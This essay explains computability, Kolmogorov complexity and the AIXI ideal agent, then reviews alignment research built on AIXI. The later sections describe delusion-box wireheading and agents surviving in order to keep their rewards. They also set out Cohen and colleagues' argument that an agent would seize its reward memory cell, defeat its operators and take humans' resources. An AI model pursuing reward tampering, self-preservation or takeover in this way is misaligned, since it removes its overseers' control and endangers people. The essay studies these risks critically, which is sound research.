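# What an Executable but Uncomputable Specification of Values Can Establish

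## Precise, executable, computable and practical definitions

An executable specification of values defines what an artificial agent should value, in mathematics or program code exact enough for an idealised computer to carry out without further human judgement. The fullest example is June Ku's MetaEthical.AI, a program that derives an AI's goals from a description of the world and the human brains in it. It is modelled on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's definition of an ideal agent. No real machine could run either in full.

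A definition can be precise without being executable, executable without being computable, and computable without being practical. People discussing such work easily confuse these four properties.

A definition can be precise without being executable, as square roots show. *Structure and Interpretation of Computer Programs*, a standard textbook, defines the square root of x as the number y such that y ≥ 0 and y² = x. Anyone can use this definition to check that 3 is the square root of 9, or to prove theorems about roots in general, but it contains no instructions for finding a root. The textbook therefore adds an old method that starts with a guess and repeatedly replaces it with the average of the guess and x divided by the guess. For the square root of 2, starting from 1, the next guesses are approximately 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.4142. The program stops once the square of its guess is within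 0.001 of x.

Brute-force search often closes this gap easily. *Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable* (Fuchs, 1992) responds to two computer scientists, Hayes and Jones, who argued that requiring specifications to be executable limits what they can express. Fuchs made their own examples executable. To find the whole-number square root of I, a machine can try 0, 1, 2 and so on until it reaches an R with R² ≤ I < (R+1)². To sort a list, it can generate every possible ordering and keep one that is in order. These programs are very slow, but they hardly differ from the original definitions. The method fails when there are no candidates a machine can list and check. Hayes and Jones also specified an approximate square root by its distance from an exact real number, and Fuchs objected that nobody could use this even to test a proposed answer.

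An executable definition may still be uncomputable. One example is the length of the shortest program that prints a given text. The instructions for finding it are simply to run every program and keep the shortest one that prints the text. A machine can carry out each step, but the search never finishes because some programs run forever.

Perfect chess is computable but impractical. A program could find the best move by working through every possible continuation of the game, and Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, list chess among the problems that become trivial with infinite computing power. The program would eventually finish, but some programs that are guaranteed to finish need more steps than the universe has room for. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Unphysically large finite computer*, guesses that clever engineering might get 10^100 computations out of our universe.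 Getting 10^(10^100) would mean outrunning the decay of matter. The averaging method for square roots, by contrast, is precise, executable, computable and practical.

### Programs, and functions that no program computes

A program is a finite list of instructions that a machine follows step by step. It takes an input and then either stops with an output or runs forever. A function pairs every input with one output, and it is computable if some program stops with the right output on every input. All general-purpose programming languages can compute the same functions, so switching languages cannot make an uncomputable function computable. Neither can a faster chip.

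The classic uncomputable function, known as the halting problem, takes a program and its input and returns "yes" if the program eventually stops and "no" if it does not. If some program H computed this function, a programmer could write a program D that reads the text of any program, uses H to find out whether that program stops when fed its own text, and does the opposite. Fed its own text, D would stop if and only if it did not stop, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

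Uncomputability is a property of a whole function over infinitely many inputs, never of a single answer. Surfing Complexity's *You can specify even when you can't implement* (2024) gives a formal specification of a program that outputs "yes" if the twin prime conjecture is true (if infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two) and "no" otherwise. The blog's author could not write the program without knowing which answer was right, but either the one-line program that prints "yes" or the one that prints "no" meets the specification. The obstacle was a missing fact about primes, not the impossibility of a general method.

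### Kolmogorov complexity

The length of the shortest program that prints a text is its Kolmogorov complexity. It matters here because AIXI uses it to weigh hypotheses and MetaEthical.AI uses it to choose between explanations of a brain's behaviour. Shen (2015), in *Around Kolmogorov complexity*, gives the definition. Fix a programming language U, write texts and programs as strings of zeros and ones, and let |p| stand for the length of program p. Then

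C(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }.

A string of a million zeros has low complexity, since a short loop prints it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because no program much shorter than the record will reproduce it.

A text's complexity depends on the language U in which it is measured. If a translator from language V into U takes v bits, then the complexity of any text measured in U exceeds its complexity measured in V by at most v. This difference hardly matters for long texts. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) quotes Kolmogorov's view that, for reasonable choices of language, the complexity of *War and Peace* is fixed "with what amounts to uniqueness". For short texts, v can be much larger than the complexity being measured. Somebody therefore has to choose U, and the definition includes no rule for choosing it.

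Running the programs one after another would get stuck on the first that never stops. The remedy is to run them all in parallel, a little at a time. Vitányi (2020), in *How incomputable is Kolmogorov complexity?*, sets out a procedure that comes to this:

```
best = length(x) + c
for t = 1, 2, 3, ... without end:
    for every program p no longer than length(x) + c:
        run p for t steps
        if p has stopped and printed x, and length(p) < best:
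            best = length(p)
    print best
```

The constant c covers the overhead of a program that contains x and prints it. Such a program always exists, so there is no need to try longer ones, and each round involves only finitely many programs.

Suppose x is 1,000 bits long and c is 50. The estimate starts at 1,050. In round 400, a 300-bit program prints x and stops, so the estimate drops to 300. Millions of rounds later, a 120-bit program does the same, and the estimate drops to 120. The estimate never rises, because the procedure only replaces it with something smaller. It never falls below the true value, because every estimate after the first is the length of a program that prints x. It eventually reaches the true value, because the shortest program stops after a finite number of steps, and the procedure has found it once t is that large.

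The estimate of 120 may not be final, because some 90-bit program may still be running. That program might print x and stop in the next round or in a trillion rounds, or it might run forever, and no general method distinguishes these cases. Vitányi proves that no program can determine when the estimate is final. If one could, we could run the procedure until that program confirmed the estimate and then read off C(x). This would make C computable, which it is not.

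The proof that C is not computable is based on a paradox about "the smallest natural number which cannot be defined by twelve English words", a phrase that defines the number in twelve English words. Shen gives the formal version. If a program could compute C, it could be used in a search program that goes through all strings one by one and prints the first whose complexity exceeds a million. If the search program takes 10,000 bits, plus 20 more to write one million in binary, then a program of 10,020 bits prints a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print, which is a contradiction. A longer search program would lead to the same contradiction with a larger target, since the target grows far faster than the number of digits needed to write it.

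The square root program also produces a series of improving guesses, but squaring a guess shows how good it is. The complexity procedure has no such check, and running it longer does not make up for the lack of one. Vitányi shows that however many steps one allows, the estimate is still too high for infinitely many strings.

### Semicomputable and limit-computable

A function is upper semicomputable if some program produces estimates that never increase and that converge on the true value. It is lower semicomputable if the estimates never decrease instead. A function that is both is computable, because the true value lies between the two estimates and the distance between them bounds the error. *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* (2023) defines computability for real-valued functions this way. Kolmogorov complexity, the standard example of an upper semicomputable function, is not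 lower semicomputable.

The universal prior, a probability distribution over all computable hypotheses that gives simpler ones more weight, is lower semicomputable. In one version, the probability of a string x is the chance that a computer fed random bits will produce output beginning with x. We can estimate this probability by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−|p|) to a total, which can only grow, each time a program p produces such output.

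Limit-computability is weaker, because the estimates may rise and fall as long as they eventually settle, even if nobody can tell when they have. Leike and Hutter (2015) give a natural example in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*. The predicted probability that x continues with y is the universal prior's probability for x followed by y, divided by its probability for x. The estimates of these two probabilities rise at different rates, so their ratio can move in either direction. Leike and Hutter prove that this ratio is limit-computable but not semicomputable from either side.

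Leike and Hutter call a program for a limit-computable function an anytime algorithm, meaning that it has a provisional answer whenever you stop it. An ordinary computer cannot provide even this for a function that is not limit-computable, and AIXI in its standard form is not limit-computable.

### Well defined but out of reach

A quantity can be well defined even when no method will find it. Each program either prints x and stops, or it does not. At least one does, because a program can contain x and print it. The lengths of the programs that print x therefore form a non-empty set of whole numbers, and every such set has a smallest member. That smallest length is C(x), which Vitányi accordingly calls "a definite natural number".

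Even when a quantity has a definite value, facts about that value may be unprovable. If we toss a coin a million times and write down the results, the string almost certainly has Kolmogorov complexity above 100,000. But by Shen's rough estimate, the usual axioms of mathematics cannot prove this about that particular string.

Constructive mathematicians reject the argument because they require a method for finding a thing before they accept that it exists. Fuchs wanted the same of any specification for something people intend to build. By that standard, neither Kolmogorov complexity nor AIXI is a proper specification. Specifications of values that use Kolmogorov complexity depend on the looser standard that most mathematicians use.

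This also gives a sense to "code for an infinitely powerful computer". In *Hypercomputer*, Yudkowsky (2016) uses the term for an imaginary device that answers questions no finite computer could, however large. The simplest has a halting oracle, a component that correctly reports whether any program stops. Kolmogorov complexity then becomes a finite job, because the machine can discard the programs that never stop, run the others to the end, and take the shortest that prints x. Code for such a machine means whatever the machine would return. Yudkowsky thinks it exceptionally unlikely that our universe contains one, but the code has a meaning whether or not the machine exists, just as "the y such that y² = x" has a meaning without a calculator.

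Ku assumes a computer with no limits on speed or memory, and also assumes that somebody can give it a full causal model, in fine physical detail, of the world and every adult's brain. The model is a separate assumption because it requires information that no amount of computing power would supply.

### The vocabulary of values

A causal model consists of variables and, for each variable, a rule for how it depends on its direct causes. It can be used to predict the effects of interventions. For example, falling air pressure moves a barometer's needle and brings storms, so the needle's movement predicts storms. But in a correct causal model, pushing the needle by hand doesn't change the weather. A causal model of a brain would give the brain's response to any input, including inputs the brain never receives.

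A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. When an agent is unsure what its actions will lead to, it calculates a total for each action by multiplying the number for each possible outcome by that outcome's probability and adding up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. In this setting, saying what an AI should value means saying which utility function it should have.

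Metaethics is the study of what moral claims mean and what, if anything, makes them true. Whether eating meat is wrong is an ethical question, but it is a metaethical question whether its wrongness would be a fact independent of anyone's attitudes or a fact about what people would condemn after careful reflection. Philosophers can leave the metaethical question open, but anyone writing a program to work out what is good has to build in some answer.

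Indirect normativity means defining an AI's goal by a process that would identify good values, rather than by listing those values. For example, the goal could be "do what these people would want if they knew more and had thought longer" instead of "reduce pain and protect freedom." Like the textbook definition of a square root, an indirect definition picks out the answer by a condition the answer must meet, so someone can write the definition without knowing the answer.

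Writing down the condition for Kolmogorov complexity let mathematicians prove theorems about a quantity they could not calculate, and determine exactly to what extent a real computer can approximate it. What have people learned by writing values down in this form?

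## AIXI as a definition of ideal agency

With unlimited computing power, playing perfect chess would be trivial, but we still wouldn't know how to program a car to drive itself. Hutter (2003) argues in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that this is because the rules of chess define winning exactly, whereas the problem of driving, or of surviving in the wild, is hard even to state. AIXI is his attempt to state all such problems in a single formula for what an ideal agent would do in any environment that a program could simulate.

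### The formula

AIXI's life consists of m cycles. In cycle k the agent takes an action a_k, such as moving a limb. The environment answers with a percept e_k, which has two parts: an observation, such as a camera image, and a number r_k, the reward. A chess player's reward might be +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. The history is the list of all actions and percepts so far. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives this rule for the next action:

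```
a_k  =  argmax   Σ    max     Σ    ...  max   Σ   (r_k + ... + r_m) · W
          a_k   e_k  a_k+1  e_k+1       a_m  e_m

W  =  Σ 2^(−|q|)  over all programs q with U(q, a_1...a_m) = e_1...e_m
```

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. W is the weight of one possible complete history. Each program q represents an environment. It runs on a reference machine U, reads actions and prints percepts. It adds 2^(−|q|) to W if it would print exactly the history's percepts given its actions. A 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as a 20-bit program. This weighting is the universal prior, adapted to an agent whose actions affect what it sees. A program that contradicts the history so far adds nothing, and AIXI learns only by eliminating programs in this way. Random environments need no separate treatment, because they are mixtures of deterministic ones.

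The bracket adds up the rewards still to come, and the max and Σ operators in front of it alternate. Each Σ averages over the percepts the environment might return, and each max picks the best action given the percepts up to that point. The order matters because the agent chooses its second action after seeing its first percept, so it can plan to try one action and switch if it fails. Chess programs look ahead in a similar way, but they use the opponent's best reply where AIXI uses a weighted average.

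### A case worked by hand

Suppose there are only two programs, A with 2 bits and B with 3 bits, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/8. The agent can go left or right, and it observes only its reward.

| | Weight | Left pays | Right pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment A | 1/4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Environment B | 1/8 | 0.4 | 1 |

If the agent lives for one cycle, left scores 0.4 × (1/4 + 1/8) = 0.15 and right scores 1 × 1/8 = 0.125, so AIXI goes left.

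If AIXI lives for two cycles, we work backward from the second. Going left first pays 0.4 in both environments, so it doesn't help tell them apart, and the best second action is left again. The score is (0.4 + 0.4) × 3/8 = 0.30. Going right first shows which environment AIXI is in. A reward of 0 rules out B, so AIXI then goes left, and this branch adds (0 + 0.4) × 1/4 = 0.10. A reward of 1 rules out A, so AIXI goes right again, and this branch adds (1 + 1) × 1/8 = 0.25. The total is 0.35, which is more than 0.30, so AIXI goes right first.

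The first action serves as an experiment, although the formula has no term for curiosity. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as AIXI's implicit solution to the problem of when to explore, which is to try things out when it expects the information to lead to more reward.

Now suppose that on a different reference machine program B takes 5 bits, so its weight is 1/32. Going left first scores 0.8 × 9/32 = 0.225, and going right first scores 0.10 + 2/32 = 0.1625. AIXI goes left twice and never finds out which environment it is in. If it is in B, it collects 0.8 when it could have had 2. Six or more cycles would solve this particular problem, because trying right once would then score higher than always going left.

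### What the optimality theorem covers

A policy is a rule that gives an action for every history. Write V(π, ν) for the total reward that policy π can expect in environment ν, and w(ν) for that environment's weight. Then for every policy π, computable or not,

Σ w(ν) · V(AIXI, ν) ≥ Σ w(ν) · V(π, ν),

where both sums run over all the environments in AIXI's prior. In words, no agent has a higher expected reward, averaged under the same prior.

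This almost restates Hutter's definition of AIXI as the policy that maximizes this sum. The existence of a maximum still needs proof. One exists if rewards are bounded, there are finitely many possible actions and percepts, and later rewards count for less, so that the total stays finite. Without such conditions there may be no best policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives the example of an agent that receives a single reward of 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button in cycle t. The agent always does better by waiting one more cycle, but it earns nothing if it never presses the button.

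The theorem concerns an average, so it does not show that AIXI is the best agent in every environment, and no agent could be. Hutter's example has two environments and two possible first actions. In one environment, the first action leads to a reward of 1 forever and the second to 0 forever. In the other, the reverse is true. The agent has to choose before it has any evidence, and either choice leaves it with a reward of 0 forever in one of the two environments.

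In a 2003 paper, Hutter made the stronger claim, without proof, that AIXI is "universally optimal", meaning roughly that no program could learn to solve problems significantly faster. He did prove that AIXI's predictions become accurate for the actions it takes. This doesn't guarantee that it chooses good actions, since the agent that always went left in the example above predicted every reward perfectly.

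Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that every policy has this property. If two policies act differently after some history, there is a simple environment that reproduces that history and then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the first policy's action, or 0 forever if it takes any other. The second policy does worse in that environment, so it does not do at least as well as the first in every environment.

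### Bad universal priors

A prior counts as universal if it gives every computable environment some positive weight, however small. Leike and Hutter show that some priors meeting this condition make AIXI perform very badly.

For any computable policy, such as "do nothing", we can build an environment that behaves exactly as the ordinary universal prior predicts while the agent follows the policy, but gives a reward of 0 forever once the agent departs from it. Leike and Hutter call this outcome hell. We can then define a new prior that gives this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary prior a weight of ε/2, where ε is a small number. The new prior is still universal because every computable environment keeps some weight.

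Let ε be 0.01, and measure future reward on a scale from 0 to 1. While the agent obeys the policy, the hell environment and the ordinary prior make identical predictions, so no experience can change their relative weights. The hell environment keeps 1/1.01 of the weight, or about 99%. Disobeying is therefore worth at most 0.0099, even if it would lead to paradise under the ordinary prior. Obeying is worth whatever the policy would earn under the ordinary prior. AIXI obeys for as long as that value is above 0.01, even if that means forever. Unlike in the worked case, a longer life does not help, because the agent could only refute its belief in hell by disobeying, which it expects would almost certainly lead there.

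Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. In one of their examples, the agent earns a reward for each bit of a sequence it predicts correctly. The built-in policy gets every third bit right, so AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior also gets a third right, which is worse than random guessing.

An indifference prior makes every policy optimal for an agent with a known lifetime of m cycles. The prior's reference machine uses the first m bits of each program to scramble the agent's actions before the environment receives them. All scramblings have equal weight, so no action has a higher expected reward than any other.

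The choice of machine matters much less for pure prediction. Switching machines changes the bound on a universal predictor's errors only by a constant, because its predictions, unlike an agent's actions, do not affect what it observes. Leike and Hutter conclude that no such guarantee can hold for AIXI. The problem arises even when the machines are similar. With ε at 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only seven extra bits to run the ordinary machine's programs.

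Leike and Hutter call such machines unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. They report that Markus Müller looked for a stable probability distribution over machines, based on how easily the machines simulate one another, and found that none exists. Requiring the chosen machine to be close to a standard machine doesn't solve the problem, because the standard must still be chosen.

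Another remedy is to force the agent to explore, as an agent called BayesExp does. In every computable environment, its average shortfall from the best possible value shrinks to zero, whatever the reference machine. But it has to take actions that it expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous. Its shortfall can also disappear because it has fallen into a trap, where no action can bring any reward and so the best possible value is zero too.

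The optimality theorem still holds for an AIXI that does nothing because its prior makes hell likely if it acts. Doing nothing has the highest expected reward under that prior. The theorem guarantees only that AIXI's actions fit its initial beliefs, which may not be sensible. This is why Leike and Hutter call AIXI a relative theory of intelligence.

### How uncomputable AIXI is

Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI is uncomputable on every reference machine. The proof resembles the one for the halting problem. If a program could compute AIXI's actions, another program could use it to build an environment that gives reward 0 while the agent acts as AIXI would and reward 1 forever once it deviates. AIXI would learn to expect almost no reward from following its policy. But the environment is computable, so it has a fixed positive weight, and the expected value of deviating is at least that weight.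 AIXI would therefore have to deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

How uncomputable AIXI is depends on the version. Some functions, such as Kolmogorov complexity, are limit-computable. For functions one level higher, a program's guesses settle only if it can consult a halting oracle. Two levels up, the program needs a stronger oracle, which answers halting questions about programs that themselves use a halting oracle. The table gives the highest level each version can require.

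| Version | Exactly optimal | Within a small margin of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Known environment that never ends | Limit-computable | Computable |
| AIXI, fixed lifetime | One level above | Limit-computable |
| AIXI, endless future, original definition | Two levels above | One level above |
| AIXI, endless future, revised definition | One level above | Limit-computable |

Choosing an exactly optimal action is one level harder than choosing a nearly optimal one because of ties. If one action is better than another, sufficiently good estimates of their values will eventually show it. If the two are exactly equal, the estimates converge, but a program cannot tell whether a tiny difference remains. Either action would do, but a program that must follow a fixed tie-breaking rule has to know whether there is a tie. Accepting any policy within a small margin of the best avoids the problem. Hutter's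 2012 article calls the fixed-lifetime formula limit-computable, which is right for the values of the actions, but the known bound for the exact choice between them is one level higher.

The original definition for an endless future is one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy because it counts rewards only in histories that never end. Some environment programs stop printing percepts, and determining which ones never stop is harder than the halting problem. The definition also leads to odd choices. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and the world then ends, while the other gives 0.01 and the world continues with no further rewards. An agent following the original definition chooses the 0.01. Under Leike and Hutter's revised definition, which counts every reward received before the end, the agent chooses the 1.

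AIXI therefore has an anytime algorithm, given the revision and a small margin of error. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also gives a limit-computable agent based on BayesExp.

### What AIXI settled and what it left as an input

AIXI gave researchers an exact object to prove things about. Hutter expected it to be universally optimal, and twelve years later Hutter and Leike proved that its main optimality properties were either trivial or dependent on the reference machine. Nobody could have refuted a looser claim, such as "rational agents tend to do well", so decisively. Others have since changed parts of the definition and worked out the consequences. For example, *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends it to agents that predict their own actions as well as their percepts. Genewein and colleagues use AIXI as the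 theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence, though they concede that such theory has arguably not been the main driver of modern AI.

The formula picks out an action only after someone specifies the reference machine, the possible actions and percepts, the reward, and either a lifetime or the rate at which later rewards lose value. The choice of machine matters, as the dogmatic prior shows, although Hutter's 2003 paper treats it as minor and calls the theory parameter-free.

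The largest gap in AIXI as a definition of values is the reward. Hutter left it outside the agent because people will be part of the agent's environment and "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". AIXI therefore receives its values as a stream of numbers, and the formula does not specify what they should measure. An agent built to maximise these numbers might do so by seizing control of their source.

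Wyeth and Hutter replace the sum of rewards with a utility function over whole histories. They prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is continuous, meaning roughly that a long enough initial part of a history nearly determines its utility. This change requires a decision about how to handle environment programs that stop printing percepts partway through. One can treat the stop as the agent's death and assign a utility to the shortened history, or treat it as ignorance about what comes next and, for instance, assume the worst continuation. Someone must still supply the utility function, which assigns numbers to sequences of actions and percepts, not to the underlying state of the world.

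## Alignment problems that AIXI made exact

"Future AI" does not refer to a specific program, so nobody can prove anything about it. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, a paper on a safer variant of AIXI, argues that without a well-defined algorithm, "all design and analysis would be hand-waving". AIXI cannot run, but it is well defined, so researchers can work out what it would do. They have used it to examine several worries about advanced AI that began as informal arguments.

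### Control of the reward signal

According to the short reference article *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky argued early on that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel instead of doing what its users were trying to train it to do. Ring and Orseau formalized this worry in 2011 in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*.

A delusion box sits between the agent and the rest of its environment. In each cycle the agent chooses an ordinary action and a program for the box to run on the next percept. At first the program passes every percept through unchanged. By rewriting it, the agent can make itself see anything, including the maximum reward of 1 in every cycle.

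The agent does not know at the start whether such a box exists. Let P be the probability it assigns to the box existing, and let r be the average reward it would expect from honest work if the box did exist. Using the box is worth at least P, because the reward is 1 if the box exists and at least 0 if it does not. Honest work is worth at most Pr + (1 − P). The first value exceeds the second once P > 1/(2 − r). If r is 0.5, the agent will use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists, but if r is 0.9, it may wait until it is about 91% sure.

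Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has already explored enough for P to get this high. But AIXI may never explore, as the dogmatic priors showed. An AIXI that expects hell if it touches the box will leave it alone, so the result does not hold for every reference machine. Ring and Orseau also support their "statements" with "arguments", which *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) points out are not complete proofs.

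They tested three other kinds of agent the same way. A goal-seeking agent, whose goal is defined by what it observes, feeds itself the observations that count as success when this is quicker than achieving the goal. A prediction-seeking agent programs the box to show it something monotonous. Only a knowledge-seeking agent, which tries to rule out as many hypotheses as possible, does not keep using the box, because it learns nothing from percepts it wrote itself. Replacing reward with another function of the agent's observations therefore does not by itself solve the problem.

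In a second model, the environment can also overwrite the agent's program. Ring and Orseau consider a simple case in which the only possible replacement is a program that sets the reward to 0 forever. A reward-maximising agent with a delusion box then gets a reward of 1 exactly as long as its code stays intact. Its best policy is therefore that of an agent whose only goal is to survive, whatever task its designers intended.

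*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes the true utility of a state from the observed reward that is supposed to measure it, and represents tampering as a function that turns true utility into observed reward. A designer can then specify the goal exactly as maximising true utility. But the agent sees only the observed reward, so it has to infer the true utility from a signal it may be able to corrupt.

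### From tampering to takeover

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the usual argument for why an agent that feeds itself a constant reward could be dangerous. The rewards continue only while the agent's computer has electricity and spare parts, so the agent has a reason to take control of anything that could interrupt the rewards.

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) tried to derive this conclusion from explicit premises in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*. Suppose that operators type in a reward that reflects how satisfied they are, and the computer stores it in a memory cell. The agent can explain its past rewards in two ways. Either reward measures the operators' satisfaction, or reward is whatever number is in the cell. Both fit all the evidence until somebody changes the cell without satisfying the operators. Cohen's later essay,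 *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, goes through the six premises:

1. The agent is at least as good as a human at coming up with hypotheses about its environment, including hypotheses about where its reward comes from.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them.
3. It does not start with a strong bias towards the intended hypothesis and against the memory-cell hypothesis.
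4. An experiment to tell the two apart is cheap, whichever of them is true.
5. If nobody could conceivably find a theoretical argument that something is impossible, an agent with enough available actions can probably do it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one at any game that it is possible to win.

The agent takes the memory-cell hypothesis seriously (by premises 1 and 3), runs the experiment, and discovers that the cell does determine its reward (by 2 and 4). It can find a way to control the cell (by 5) and defeat the people who try to stop it (by 6). Protecting the cell for as long as possible could use up any amount of resources. The University of Oxford's *Future AI could present a serious danger to humans* summarises the conclusion that the agent would outcompete people for energy and leave them none for growing food.

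Several of the premises are claims about what is likely, so the argument is not a theorem. But with the premises listed, a critic has to say which one fails, and critics have challenged the first. They argue that an advanced agent may not be trying to maximise reward, because training strengthens whatever behaviour led to reward, which need not produce an agent that has reward as its goal. Cohen replies with the example of an agent that gets 50 attempts at each of a series of unfamiliar video games. It can do well only by working out what earns reward and then doing that.

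The reply shows that such an agent must model its reward, but not that it would want reward gained by cheating. A person can study how a game awards points without wanting to edit the score file. AIXI maximises reward by definition, so it cannot help settle whether trained agents are like this person.

Cohen accepts that the other premises can also fail. An agent that has only ever played chess might have a strong bias against the memory-cell hypothesis, because "reward comes from winning" is much simpler than a description of the Earth with a computer on it. Cohen expects this bias to disappear in agents that work in the real world, because they have to model it anyway. Premise 4 is doubtful for an agent that cares only about the near future, since even a short experiment would use up much of the time it cares about. Premise 5 may fail if the agent and its operator are sealed in a room together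 during each episode. Premise 2 may fail for an agent trained to stay close to what a human would do.

Cohen doubts that many developers would choose such designs by accident. The essay gives a 10% chance that every dangerously advanced agent built by people who ignore the argument would break at least one premise. Cohen calls the essay's figures optimistic, but they are personal judgements that the theory of AIXI neither supports nor contradicts.

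### An agent that believes it stands outside the world

AIXI's hypotheses predict its percepts but not its actions, so none of them describes a world that contains the computer AIXI runs on. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but knows that the game is not simulating the player. A real AI would need to know that it is part of the world and that the laws of physics apply to its computations.

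The obvious repair is to make the agent predict its own actions as well as its percepts. Researchers generally assumed this would fail, but nobody had proved it. Wyeth and Hutter studied the repaired agent, which they call joint AIXI. It treats the history of actions and percepts as a single string and applies the universal prior to all of it. It then calculates how likely each percept is to come next, given the string so far, including its latest action.

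Ordinary AIXI reweights its hypotheses by how well they predict percepts, and joint AIXI also counts how well they predict the agent's actions. Those actions are harder to compute than anything the hypotheses can generate, so the true explanation of the history is not among the hypotheses. The usual proofs that predictions become accurate therefore do not apply, so Wyeth and Hutter studied the worst case, in which an adversary picks the actions.

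Wyeth and Hutter used an extremely simple environment in which the agent outputs 0 or 1 and its reward is the same digit. Ordinary AIXI handles this environment well because one of its hypotheses is a short program that copies the action. However long the history gets, the probability that its prior gives to the rewards never falls below a fixed level set by that program's weight. Wyeth and Hutter adapt an earlier theorem about sequence prediction to prove that, for some infinite sequences of actions, joint AIXI's probability for the correct reward does not converge to 1. The probability it gives to the whole sequence of rewards then shrinks to zero.

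No program can generate such a sequence, and joint AIXI might never choose one. The theorem shows there is no guarantee that joint AIXI predicts well for every choice of actions, but it does not settle whether joint AIXI would predict badly when it chooses its own.

Normalising the universal prior partly fixes this failure. The prior's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1, because some programs reproduce the history so far and then print nothing more. Normalising divides each probability by their total. If the prior gives 0.6 to the correct reward and 0.001 to the wrong one, with the remaining 0.399 missing, normalising raises the correct reward's probability to 0.6/0.601, or about 0.998. Wyeth and Hutter prove that in every deterministic environment covered by AIXI's prior, the normalised probability of the correct percept approaches 1 if the interaction never ends,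 even when an adversary picks the actions.

In the copying environment, joint AIXI therefore keeps assigning probability to there being no next reward, rather than continuing to expect the wrong one. Wyeth and Hutter think normalising is unlikely to also work in environments with random percepts, but the problem is open. Their positive result concerns only prediction, and an agent can predict well and still act badly.

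### Other agents as complex as oneself

When two AIXIs meet, neither includes the other among its hypotheses, because AIXI considers only computable hypotheses and is not itself computable. Adding AIXI to the set of hypotheses does not help, because the best agent for the larger set may be even harder to compute and so missing from that set.

In game theory, the grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that includes the best strategy for a player who is unsure which strategies in the set the others are using. Kalai and Lehrer posed it in 1993, and several impossibility results followed. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) gives a general solution that relies on a reflective oracle, a device that Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano introduced in 2015.

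A program can query the oracle about whether some program will output, say, "left" with probability above p. That program may itself query the oracle. The oracle answers yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

These random answers avoid the contradiction used to prove the halting problem unsolvable. Suppose a program T asks the oracle whether T itself will output "left" with probability above 1/2, then outputs "right" if the answer is yes and "left" if it is no. A fixed answer of yes would be false because T would always output "right", and a fixed answer of no would be false because T would always output "left". But if the oracle answers yes or no with equal probability, T outputs "left" with probability exactly 1/2, which is the one case where the oracle may answer at random.

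The oracle also handles the ties that make exact AIXI so hard to compute. An agent choosing between two actions can query the oracle for the one with the higher value. If their values are equal, the oracle may return either action, and both are optimal.

The strategies available to programs with such an oracle include every computable strategy and the best responses to beliefs about which of the available strategies the other players are using. In matching pennies, two players each show one side of a coin. The first wins if the sides match and the second wins if they differ, so each wants to predict the other without being predictable. Wyeth and colleagues prove that if the players know the rules, start with suitably broad beliefs about each other, and play repeatedly, they end up playing approximately as in a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody can gain by changing strategy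 alone.

When the players do not know the rules, the proof requires them to explore. It uses Thompson sampling, in which an agent draws a hypothesis at random, with more likely hypotheses drawn more often, and acts for a while as if it were true. A player that simply maximised expected reward might decide exploring was too dangerous, as AIXI does under a dogmatic prior.

A limit-computable reflective oracle exists, so these agents have anytime algorithms, and their exact choices are easier to approximate than AIXI's are known to be. But the proofs assume that the players have unlimited computing power and all consult the same oracle. A Nash equilibrium also isn't always a good outcome. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so the equilibrium is for both to defect, even though both would do better if both cooperated.

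Meulemans and colleagues combine reflective oracles with an agent that predicts its own actions, and reach a different result for this game. Each of the agent's hypotheses describes a whole universe that includes the agent. The simplicity prior gives more weight to universes in which agents resemble one another, because two similar agents take less code to describe than two unrelated ones. The agent's choice is therefore evidence about what similar agents will choose.

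Suppose mutual cooperation pays each player 3 and mutual defection pays each 1, while a lone defector gets 4 and the other player gets 0. An agent that treats the other's choice as independent of its own gains 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. An agent that thinks the other will make the same choice with probability s expects a payoff of 3s if it cooperates and s + 4(1 − s) if it defects, so it cooperates if s is above 2/3. Two such agents that know they are exact copies will both cooperate, because for them s = 1.

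Meulemans and colleagues prove that their agents approach a state in which each agent's policy is nearly the best given its beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to it. The agents' cooperation depends on evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would give an agent reason to expect the best outcome. Supporters of causal decision theory reject this rule because an agent's choice to cooperate does not cause its copy to cooperate. The proof shows what follows from the evidential rule, but philosophers still disagree about whether the rule is rational.

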